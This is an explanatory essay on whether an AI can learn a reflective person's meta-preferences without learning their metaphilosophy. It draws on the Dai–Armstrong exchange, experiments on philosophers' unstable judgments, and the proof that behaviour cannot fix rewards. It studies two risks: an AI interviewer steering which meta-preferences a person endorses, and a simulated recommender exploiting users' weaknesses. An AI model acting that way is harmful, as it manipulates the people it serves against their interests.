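# Extracting a reflective person's meta-preferences for an AI to act on, and whether this requires solving metaphilosophy

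## The task and the 2019 exchange that posed it

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, or about how one should form, weigh or revise them. A smoker who wishes they didn't crave cigarettes has one, and so does a philosopher who wants to hold whatever view survives the best arguments. Meta-preferences matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, because what people want is often inconsistent or unfinished. An AI that acts on someone's behalf needs a way to decide which of their wants to count and how to fill the gaps. One natural proposal is for the AI to follow the person's own views about how to do this.

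It is fairly clear what that would involve for the smoker. The philosopher is a harder case, because wanting to hold whatever views survive the best arguments specifies a method but not a result. In 2019 Wei Dai argued that getting such a person's meta-preferences right seems to amount to learning metaphilosophy from them. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and what makes a philosophical method good. Dai is a computer engineer with a background in cryptography and digital currency who has long written on AI safety and decision theory. He has also discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

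### Preferences, and preferences about them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". It is an evaluation because it concerns value rather than fact, and it is subjective because it belongs to an agent, so "Ann prefers X to Y" can be true whether or not X is better. It is comparative because it relates two items, whereas a word like "good" applies to one. Strict preference is also asymmetric, so anyone who prefers X to Y does not prefer Y to X.

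A preference for X over Y is object-level when X and Y are states of the world or of one's own life, such as a preference for tea over coffee, or for a job near one's parents over a better-paid job abroad. It is a meta-preference when X and Y are themselves preferences, or ways of arriving at preferences. If S is smoking, N is not smoking and ≻ means "is preferred to", the reluctant smoker has the object-level preference S ≻ N and the meta-preference (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N). These rank different pairs of things, so the smoker's conflict is between levels and does not violate asymmetry.

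The modern discussion goes back to Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. Many animals want things, but as far as he could tell, only human beings also want to have or to lack particular desires. He called a creature without such second-order desires a wanton. Frankfurt (2005) later traced the capacity to a division within consciousness that lets people observe what they feel as if from a distance, and then approve or disapprove of it, or want to be a different sort of person. Richard Jeffrey formalized the idea in "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). He took the objects of preference to be propositions. That someone prefers N to S is itself a proposition, so it can also be an object of preference. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen attacked the assumption that people pursue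 their self-interest in every act, and argued that economists need rankings of preference rankings to describe action from commitment. John Harsanyi had already given each person two orderings, an ethical one and a subjective one. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen objected that this leaves no basis for choosing when the two orderings disagree.

Sen's rankings compare whole orderings, while Frankfurt's smoker or addict objects to a single desire. A person who puts work before family might rank the opposite ordering above the one they live by, including all the changes it would bring to their other choices. Economists have since also given the idea a weaker reading. In the model in *Preference over preferences*, preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one held it, so the agent values the act of willingly giving up one thing for another. That reading suits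 some cases, but it does not fit the philosopher, who wants to hold the right view and would take little comfort in behaving as if they held it.

A person can have preferences at more than two levels. *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich on a smoker, John, who would prefer to prefer not to smoke. John can then ask himself how strongly he holds that second-order preference. If he prefers it to his preference for smoking, his third-order judgment ratifies it, and he has more reason to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If he prefers smoking, the wish to be rid of the habit may fade over time. Stanovich rejects philosophers' tendency to treat the highest level a person reaches as the true self. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Preferences at any level may need replacing,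 since a higher-order judgment is not guaranteed to be good for the person who makes it. An AI's designers therefore cannot assume that a meta-preference overrides an object-level preference merely because it is higher-order.

Meta-preferences also cover how preferences change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes changes that follow from new beliefs from changes in what a person values. Someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste, and few people would object to losing a preference that way. Changes in basic values are more contentious. A person may welcome changes that come from argument or wider experience but want to resist those that come from advertising or exhaustion. These are meta-preferences about how values form, and a person can hold them without a settled opinion on which values they should end up with.

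The philosopher of the opening example has a strong version of such a view. Theorists of welfare have long appealed to what the philosopher Richard Arneson called ideally considered preferences, those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to determine these from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. Theorists usually use the idea as a test of what is good for somebody, but some people adopt it as their own aim. These people, called reflective thinkers here, try to work out their values by doing philosophy and regard their present opinions as provisional.

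Doing philosophy requires metaphilosophical judgments. A reflective thinker constantly has to decide such things as whether a monstrous-seeming implication is a reason to give up an attractive moral theory or to distrust the reaction, how much it should count that equally careful people disagree, and when a thought experiment is too strange to be informative. Thinkers mostly show their answers in how they handle particular cases, and may never state them. People dispute whether such questions have correct answers. One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* found it plausible that no correct metaphilosophy exists and that people improvise from their priors and surroundings.

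### Armstrong's proposal and Dai's reply

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published "A theory of human values" in 2019. He wanted a procedure for turning one person's incomplete and contradictory preferences into a single utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, which an AI could pursue. He wanted a utility function because such functions carry over more easily to new situations and are less likely to drift when a system modifies itself.

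Armstrong starts from the comparisons a person makes inside their own mental models, such as that one outcome would be better than another or that some action was a mistake. Elsewhere he calls these partial preferences. He treats meta-preferences the same way, as preferences over preferences or over methods of combining them. A procedure he calls synthesis merges all of these into one objective, and the person's strongly held meta-preferences can alter the procedure itself. The person's own views about their values therefore help settle what those values are, and Armstrong needs no outside theory of what they ought to be.

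Armstrong counts only preferences that people have, or would have, in reasonable situations, because under sufficiently unusual conditions people can come to endorse almost anything. This excludes most idealised reflection from his evidence. Under coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Armstrong says the preferences people would have in that condition are not directly relevant, because it is so far from normal. But a person may now, in an ordinary frame of mind, wish that their preferences were more like the ones such a process would generate. Armstrong treats that wish as a meta-preference and includes it in the synthesis like any other, so a reflective thinker's central wish does enter the scheme.

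That February, Dai had argued in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that unsolved philosophical problems stand in the way of a good outcome from AI. His first comment under Armstrong's post was that the scheme seemed to presuppose moral anti-realism, the view that no moral facts hold independently of what anyone prefers. Another commenter guessed that Dai would rather teach AIs metaphilosophy, and asked how anyone would know when they had found the right way to do it. The commenter thought that people must at some point hand control to a framework or reflection procedure specified in advance, and that Armstrong's might already be close to good enough. Dai answered that he saw some small hope of a solution that would be clearly right to most philosophically sophisticated people. The methods of mathematics and science were perhaps once just as confusing, and nearly everyone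 now agrees on them. If no such solution arrived in time, he thought, the world would need to coordinate so that competition did not force lock-in, where values are fixed and later reflection can no longer change them.

Dai's main point was that many people have what look like terrible meta-preferences, so a scheme that relies on them could go badly wrong. He would worry less if Armstrong applied the scheme to someone like William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on moral uncertainty and helped found the effective altruism movement. But he added, in brackets, that correctly extracting MacAskill's meta-preferences "seems equivalent to learning metaphilosophy from William".

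Armstrong's first reply did not address the caveat. He said that where people's meta-preferences are terrible, he would give more weight to their preferences and less to their meta-preferences. Dai had added that if moral realism is true, people whose meta-preferences lead them to different values cannot all be right. Armstrong answered that moral realism is ill-defined and that different people might have different moral truths. Dai then returned to the caveat and asked whether the AI needs to learn how to do philosophy if MacAskill wants to figure out his values by doing philosophy. If it does, Dai asked, how would Armstrong get around the obstacles to machines learning metaphilosophy that Dai had described in an earlier post?

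Armstrong offered two ways in which an AI might get a metaphilosophy out of MacAskill. It could run a simulation of him until the simulated MacAskill thinks he has found a good one, in which case he does the philosophical work and the AI only has to simulate him accurately. Or it could search for a description of metaphilosophy to which MacAskill would say yes, in which case the AI has to find candidate descriptions and predict his verdict on them. Somebody would still have to apply the resulting metaphilosophy before MacAskill has any values to act on.

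Armstrong did not claim that his scheme would do either of these things. He said it would most likely produce something that MacAskill could partly understand and partly accept. MacAskill would see why the AI had built it that way, but would find that it did not fit together as he would like and that it contained ad hoc elements and intrusions from object-level preferences. Armstrong regarded this as the scheme working as intended. He wanted an adequate synthesis, one that respects strongly held preferences and avoids disaster, and he doubted that an optimal one exists. He had already written in the post that people are often contrarian, and that an AI may be unable to construct any synthesis of a person's preferences that the person would explicitly endorse.

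### Dai's claim as an argument

Dai made his point in one bracketed clause and a short follow-up, leaving some steps implicit. The full argument is as follows.

1. Armstrong's scheme settles a person's final object-level preferences by way of that person's own meta-preferences.
2. MacAskill wants to figure out his values by doing philosophy.
3. That want is a meta-preference, and it picks out a method without listing the values that the method will yield.
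4. To act on such a meta-preference, an AI must work out where the method leads, and for that it must be able to tell good philosophy from bad as MacAskill would.
5. To be able to tell good philosophy from bad as MacAskill would is to have learned his metaphilosophy.
6. Conversely, an AI that has learned his metaphilosophy has learned the meta-preferences that settle his values.
7. Therefore, correctly extracting MacAskill's meta-preferences is equivalent to learning metaphilosophy from him.

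Dai himself states premises 1 and 2 and the conclusion, which he softens with "seems". Premise 3 spells out what the example involves. Premises 4 and 5 supply the steps between his question about learning to do philosophy and his claim about learning metaphilosophy. Premise 6 is needed because an equivalence has to hold in both directions.

Premise 2 gives Dai's own view of MacAskill. Dai says only that he thinks MacAskill wants to find his values in this way. He quotes nothing of MacAskill's in support, and MacAskill takes no part in the exchange. The argument does not depend on Dai being right about him, since any reflective thinker could take MacAskill's place. The conclusion is only about learning metaphilosophy from one man, whose idea of good philosophy might be mistaken, whereas Dai had hoped earlier in the thread for a solution that most philosophically sophisticated people would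 recognise as right.

Before an AI can act on a reflective thinker's meta-preferences, someone must collect evidence of them from what the person writes, says and does. The AI has to infer the meta-preferences from that evidence, combine them with the person's other preferences, and extrapolate to conclusions the person has not yet reached. Its developers have to train a model that can do this and test whether it understands the person correctly. The person will still be thinking when the AI begins to act, so the AI also needs a way to act on provisional conclusions.

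## Collecting evidence of a person's meta-preferences

Some meta-preferences are easy to ask about, such as a smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes, but views about philosophical method are harder to collect because thinkers seldom spell them out.

### Kinds of meta-preference

In the simplest meta-preferences, a person endorses or rejects a preference they already have, as the smoker does. Armstrong describes a wider class, called unendorsed factors, in an earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*. These are influences on a person's decisions that the person would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry. People often fail to notice them. An employer may sincerely say that prejudice should play no part in hiring and still have a hiring record that shows it. The statement is then evidence of a meta-preference against the prejudice that the record reveals.

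Other meta-preferences concern the kind of person someone wants to be, and may not identify a specific desire they want to be rid of. For example, someone who wants to be more generous might mean that they want to give more or that they want to enjoy giving, and an AI would have to find out which.

Preferences about how to resolve conflicts come closer to philosophical method. For example, some people will give up strong reactions to keep a few simple principles, while others would rather keep the reactions and accept an untidy set of values. Such preferences often have exceptions. Armstrong retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whose waitress offers him apple or blueberry pie. He orders apple, but when she returns to say that there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Many people would not want to decide like that, and would endorse a rule that the options they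 turn down should not affect their choice among the rest. Yet a guest who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks the same rule, since the choice depends on a larger slice being available. Armstrong thinks it perfectly reasonable to side with the guest, but this requires a higher-level preference about when the rule should give way, and an AI that had collected only the rule would wrongly treat the guest's choice as a mistake.

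Finally, some meta-preferences are conditional, such as "if I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to prefer X." This is the reflective thinker's central wish, and its content depends on what they would find convincing. Two people can both share this wish and disagree about almost every application, because when a valid argument has an intolerable conclusion, one accepts the conclusion and the other takes it as proof that a premise is false.

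### Where the evidence comes from

Asking people what they want is the most direct way to learn their meta-preferences, and the only practical way to learn many of them. But the accuracy of their answers depends on how well they know themselves, and people like to describe themselves as open to argument whether or not they are.

People give something up when they choose, so their choices can correct flattering self-descriptions. But choices mostly show object-level preferences, and an addict's purchases are weak evidence of whether the addict wants to be one. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI infers a person's goals while helping to achieve them, and assumes that the person knows what those goals are. *Learning (meta-)preferences* notes that when stated and revealed preferences conflict, nothing in the method favours either, and behaviour alone cannot settle the matter.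 Choosing may also change what a person likes. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like their selected options more and their rejected ones less. Part of this effect may be an artefact. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that the usual experimental design can produce an apparent shift when a choice merely reflects a preference the participant already had.

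Published work is more considered than either, and it shows how a thinker handles arguments as well as what they conclude. A philosopher who rejects a theory in print because of a single counterexample reveals something about their method that they might never say in an interview. But philosophers also write for referees, defend positions to see how far they can be taken, and sign joint papers that state only what all the co-authors could accept.

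An interviewer can ask about whatever the other sources leave out, but may also shape the answers. *Learning (meta-)preferences* raises this concern about AIs, since an AI could influence which meta-preferences a person endorses by choosing what to ask. A language model can ask far more follow-up questions than a human researcher would, and each is another chance to steer the person. Armstrong suggests guarding against this by using data that the AI cannot influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. For a philosopher, that is a reason to start with the books and papers they wrote before the AI began asking questions.

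### One-step hypotheticals

A person's writings and past behaviour will not cover everything, because people consider very few of their preferences at any one time. To fill the gaps, Armstrong proposes one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that get a person to make a comparison without putting them in an unusual state of mind or leading them through a long argument.

Armstrong sets out the idea in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. He considers all the brief interventions that could happen in a short period, perhaps a week, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television in the background. Each intervention *h* would lead the person to picture some situation and judge one version of it better than another. That judgment, which the person need not say aloud, is *f(h)*. Armstrong also requires that *h* be the first such intervention in the period, so that earlier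 ones have not already affected the reaction. Nobody could try all these interventions on a real person, so the AI has to estimate *f* from whatever evidence it has.

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines the many answers someone might give if asked how much they would pay for a small violin. The prices vary widely, with a mean of about 5.5, and depend partly on the time of day and on whether the questioner accurately describes the violin as handmade. The mean is therefore only one candidate for the person's true valuation. An AI might instead decide that the person's evening self represents them best, or that their liking for handmade things is a passing reaction to a word. Armstrong would use the person's meta-preferences to decide. In practice, he adds, an AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed, so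 it would have to fill in the rest from patterns in how the person values other things.

Asking a question can also create the preference it seems to uncover. A commenter, Avturchin, asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force a choice that could easily have gone the other way. In his example, someone answers at random whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, and later finds reasons why the answer must be right. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. He expected answers to novel questions to contradict one another more than answers to familiar ones, but not to be random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions was informative. The later rationalising did not trouble him, because the AI would never actually ask most of the questions. This keeps the procedure from changing the real person, but it does not show that the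 AI has estimated a preference the person already had, since the imagined question may have produced the imagined answer.

### What the limit on argument leaves out

One-step hypotheticals can include philosophical thought experiments. Armstrong mentions the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Most people recoil from it, and that first reaction is the kind of evidence he wants.

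Adding people to a world where everyone is very happy does not seem to make it worse, provided the new people have lives worth living, though less good, and harm nobody. Bringing everyone to the same level of well-being, in a way that raises the total, then seems to make the world better, although the original people become a little less happy. Repeating these two steps often enough leads to the repugnant conclusion. An AI that asked a person about each step and the conclusion separately would get three confident answers that cannot all be right. It would learn that the person's reactions conflict, but not which of them the person would give up after comparing the drawbacks of giving up each one, reading the objections and returning to the problem over several years. A reflective person wants their values to rest on that later judgment.

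Armstrong sets this limit because the longer a questioner works on someone, the more extreme the preferences it can produce. He accepts a conditional meta-preference only if a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, would meet its condition. "If I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to prefer X" therefore counts only when the argument is brief. A commenter on the violin example raised the opposite worry, that people's opinions usually become more valid when they think for longer, so the early answers may be the tainted ones. A length limit cannot separate good arguments from manipulation, because both can be long. Separating them requires a view about what makes an argument good, and the AI was collecting evidence to learn the person's view on that question.

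A philosopher's publications can provide some evidence of their meta-preferences, because they record long chains of reasoning that the philosopher followed without an AI choosing the steps. But this evidence covers only the problems the philosopher worked on.

### Whether reflective people give stable answers

All of this assumes that careful thinkers have fairly settled views to report. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of familiar cases affects professional philosophers' judgments about them. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side-track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. Of the philosophers who saw Push first, 73% rated the two actions morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first.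 Two comparison groups of non-philosophers showed effects of similar size.

The order also affected which principles philosophers later endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 46% after seeing Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of scenarios so that both favored the same answer, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among philosophers with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel thinks the order influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and they then picked principles to justify them.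 If he is right, a stated principle is poor evidence of the method that produced a verdict.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested philosophers under better conditions for reflection. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, and 39% of them rated the cases equivalently, compared with 54% of the other participants. But the order of the cases affected their answers just as much as it affected the others' answers.

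The researchers also varied the wording of a choice between a safe and a risky programme for responding to a disaster. When the options were described by how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 32% when equivalent options were described by how many would be saved. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who were familiar with the problems, claimed expertise, or said they had held stable opinions beforehand. An AI should therefore be wary when a person says a view is settled.

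The finding about principles held up less well. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, with no detectable difference between the two. The researchers did find that the cases they showed affected philosophers' views on whether harming someone face to face is worse than harming them at a distance. So there is fairly strong evidence that verdicts on cases shift, but mixed evidence that general principles shift with them. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post about a later study, allows at most a piecemeal defence of philosophers' intuitions, in which philosophers resist some irrelevant factors better than laypeople do in some circumstances.

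In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the standard methods of ethics against these results. He argues that expertise with thought experiments depends on considering scenarios in their theoretical context, which a survey does not supply. That would protect much of philosophical practice, but it counts against one-step hypotheticals, which also present cases quickly and in isolation. The experiments also don't show how unstable any one philosopher's answers are. A gap of 16 points implies that the order changed the answers of at least roughly 16% of people, and most of the others may have answered the same way in either order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could measure the effect because they showed different orders to different people. An AI studying one person cannot get a fresh first reaction twice, so it would have to predict how that person would have answered in the other order.

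Other experiments have tested whether people recognise their own moral views. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some participants rated general principles and others rated current controversies. The researchers then asked them to read out three of their answers and explain them. A hidden paper slip had reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of email now appeared to support it. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. People were more likely to notice the reversal of a strong opinion, but they still missed almost a third of reversals where they had chosen an endpoint of the scale. People who described their moral convictions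 as strong were no better at noticing the change.

The effect can last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered some of 140 people's answers on political issues and found shifts in their attitudes a week later. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that this happens because people look at the answers attributed to them and infer what their reasons must have been. Other results are more mixed. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, found that Swedish voters detected no more than 22% of altered answers. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, and their participants were less confident about altered answers even when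 they had not detected the alteration.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) measured the pupils of people who had chosen between two pictures and were then shown the rejected one as their choice. Their pupils widened on the swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap, which suggests that people often noticed and kept quiet. The experiments involved 64 people and judgments of beauty, so they do not settle what happens with moral views. The practical risk for an interviewer is much the same whether or not people notice. If an AI sums up someone's position wrongly and asks them to explain it, they may well accept the summary and give reasons for it.

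### What MacAskill's published work shows

Dai's example of a reflective thinker, William MacAskill, has a long public record that no AI interviewer could have influenced. He wrote *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, about what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he warns against locking in present values and favours a world that keeps exploring moral ideas. He also co-wrote "What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?" (2021), a short statement on method in population ethics with more than two dozen authors.

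| What the work commits him to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| People should give weight to several moral theories according to how likely they find each one, instead of simply following their favourite (*Moral Uncertainty*). | How to arrive at those probabilities, and how far a strong reaction to one case should move them. |
| Learning more about ethics can be worth a real cost (*Moral Uncertainty*). | Which kinds of inquiry count as learning, and when a person has done enough. |
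| A theory of population ethics is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion (the 2021 statement). | How much the implication counts against a theory, and whether any implication would be decisive. |
| Society should avoid lock-in and leave room for long reflection and debate (*What We Owe the Future*). | How to tell when the better argument has won, as opposed to the more persuasive one. |

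These commitments support Dai's guess that MacAskill regards moral opinions as open to revision. But they are mostly claims about what people or societies ought to do, so an AI that treated them as his wishes about his own values would be making an inference. The left-hand column would be enough to rule out some options, such as fixing his values at his current best guess. The right-hand column contains most of what the AI would need to do philosophy as he would. The AI might recover some of that from how he argues about particular cases, though two of the three works have co-authors whose judgment is mixed with his.

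### Reasons behind the preferences

Even a complete list of comparisons might be the wrong thing to collect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that AI researchers should not treat the preferences as basic. A ranking or scoring of options leaves out the concepts a person used to reach it.

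An AI that records a person's meta-preferences and their strength, but not the reasons for them, may be unable to predict what the person will object to in a new case. Two people might want equally strongly to keep advertising from shaping their values, one because advertisements bypass judgment and the other because advertisers have something to sell. The AI would record the same meta-preference for both. But if a volunteer with nothing to gain showed them a film made to work entirely on the emotions, only the first would object.

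Armstrong could reply that the AI should collect the reasons too, as further meta-preferences about which influences are acceptable. That would distinguish the two people, but the AI would still have to know what the first person counts as bypassing judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems learn the meaning of the evaluative concepts people use when they decide. A philosopher's would include "ad hoc", "question-begging" and "too strange to be informative". An AI that learned to apply such terms as one particular philosopher does would already have learned a good part of that person's method.

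Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and conclude that an AI assistant should follow the norms that make for a good assistant instead of trying to match its user's preferences. A good assistant to a reflective thinker would presumably still need to know what that person counts as a good reason, so the evidence is needed either way. But people readily give reasons, even for positions they never took. A reason that a philosopher has relied on in print for several different problems, even when it counted against their other views, is better evidence than one they give when an interviewer asks them to explain a single answer.

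## Why the evidence does not fix the meta-preferences

Suppose an AI has a record of everything a person has written, said and done, and can predict what they would do in any situation. It still has to decide which parts of that behaviour show what the person wants and which show haste, habit or bad judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not settle this, and argued that a preference for simple explanations does not settle it either.

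### Planners and rewards

Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what someone wants from how they act. A reward function *R* describes what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A policy π describes what the person does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the two with a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all of the person's biases and skill at getting what they want.

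An observer wants to know a person's reward function *R* but can see at most their policy π. Most methods infer *R* from π by assuming that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. But people depart from this in systematic ways, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can learn when the planner is unknown too. They assumed the observer knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is trivial. Let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so that *p*(*R*) = π for every *R*.

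A smoker abstains at home and at work but smokes at parties. Most people would say she wants to stop but gives in when others are smoking. The table compares that explanation with four others that fit her behaviour equally well. Each cell in the two reward columns gives the reward for abstaining, then the reward for smoking. The last column shows in how many of the three situations an AI that maximised that row's reward would give her what she wants, assuming she does want to stop.

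| Explanation | Reward at home and at work | Reward at parties | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward, except at parties, where she takes the lower | 3 of 3 |
| Fully rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always takes the higher reward | 2 of 3 |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always takes the lower reward | 1 of 3 |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Does what she does whatever the rewards are | Anything from 0 to 3 |
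| Weak-willed, with signs reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the lower reward, except at parties, where she takes the higher | 0 of 3 |

An AI that took her to be fully rational would offer her cigarettes at parties. With the signs reversed, it would offer them everywhere.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video recommender to show how exploiting people's weaknesses as well as their preferences can harm them. Whether a simulated user finished a video depended partly on their tastes and partly on their susceptibility to tricks such as cliffhangers. When the recommender used data on both to pick the video each user was most likely to finish, users finished it about 77% of the time and ended up about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. When it picked the video each user would most enjoy,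 they finished only 46% of the time but ended up about 3 points better off. The sizes of these effects depend on payoffs that Gorman and Armstrong chose, but an AI that treated every finished video as a satisfied preference would make the same choices as the first recommender.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with inferring a person's preferences, using a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity or the angel theory over the other, but this does not matter in practice because both make the same predictions. Two explanations of a person can also make identical predictions, but they can lead an AI to act very differently. A commenter gives the example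 of an AI that decides people drink coffee because of some limitation and would rather not. Another AI might decide that people want heroin and abstain by mistake, since anyone who tried it would then act as though they wanted it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

1. Any explanation that fits already contains the policy, because applying its planner to its reward produces the policy. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
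2. A few short instructions turn the policy into the fully rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations. For the fully rational one, give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and have the planner take the highest reward.
3. Those three are therefore close to the simplest explanations that fit.
4. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a short instruction, so any explanation is about as simple as its opposite.

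This holds for any programming language that can express the instructions briefly. The small differences in length don't help much in choosing between explanations. If each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, a reversed explanation that is three bits longer starts at one-eighth the probability of the original. Observing more behaviour doesn't change that ratio, because any behaviour that counts against one explanation counts equally against the other.

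Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable explanation has to include the strength of each bias in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that nobody has found a simple method for inferring values from behaviour, despite a very long search.

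These reasons show that a reasonable explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the degenerate ones, as the conjecture claims. Behaviour is itself complex, and if people do pursue goals through flawed planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might use that explanation. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer. The conjecture holds only if there is no simple way to compute facts about bias from behaviour, which remains unproved. But the problem of reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to leave an AI unsure whether to give someone what they want or the opposite.

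An AI may predict people very well and still be unable to determine their meta-preferences from the evidence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires when that helps to predict it. He calls this the intentional stance. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this with attributing preferences in order to satisfy them. Failed predictions can correct attributions made for prediction, but they cannot help the AI decide between explanations that predict the same things.

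### Recent results on what behaviour reveals

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that behaviour can reveal a good deal about rewards once researchers assume enough about the planner, but some ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a standard result for people who choose better actions more often, according to a known rule. Their behaviour fixes the reward only up to a potential, which works like a credit that a person receives on entering a situation and gives back on leaving it. Adding such credits changes the rewards without changing what the person does.

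Researchers can pick one reward from this family by convention, but the convention does not make their assumption about the planner true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability has some reward of the assumed kind that explains it. So the method returns a specific reward even if the person does not choose in the assumed way, and that reward may not be theirs.

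Observing people in varied situations helps in some cases. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a proof that a learned reward carries over to new environments if the observed ones differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, even when the exact reward is unknown. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the person to be slightly wrong about their objective, or more or less random than the learner assumes. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the person's own behaviour does. But the person must still act as if pursuing a reward close to the true one, and the weak-willed smoker at parties acts as if pursuing the opposite.

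Other papers relax different assumptions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks rewards that preserve how players respond to each other, rather than the exact rewards, but it assumes that some of the players are approximately optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that most earlier methods assume a person behaves in a fixed way over time, and instead studies people who are still learning. Such people are closer to a reflective thinker, but studying them requires an assumption about how they learn. None of these results contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, who placed no restrictions on the planner.

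### Bias as what the person disowns

In *Learning (meta-)preferences* (2016), Armstrong had earlier proposed letting the person decide what counts as a bias. In his model, an AI starts with the person's revealed preferences and corrects them with a bias term. The person's higher-order preferences alone determine that term, so something counts as a bias only if the person disowns it at some level. The AI treats the smoker's smoking at parties as a bias if she disowns it, and as one of her preferences if she doesn't.

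In this model, higher-level preferences overrule lower-level ones. For example, someone may have a second-order preference against their procrastination, but a third-order preference for keeping their imagination may overrule part of it. Armstrong stops at meta-meta-meta-preferences because an endless series might not converge. He assumes that people know their own meta-preferences only imperfectly, and he hopes for an AI that could do this kind of philosophy better than they can. Such an AI would come up with cases like the polite guest's choice of cake on its own and work out that people would side with the guest.

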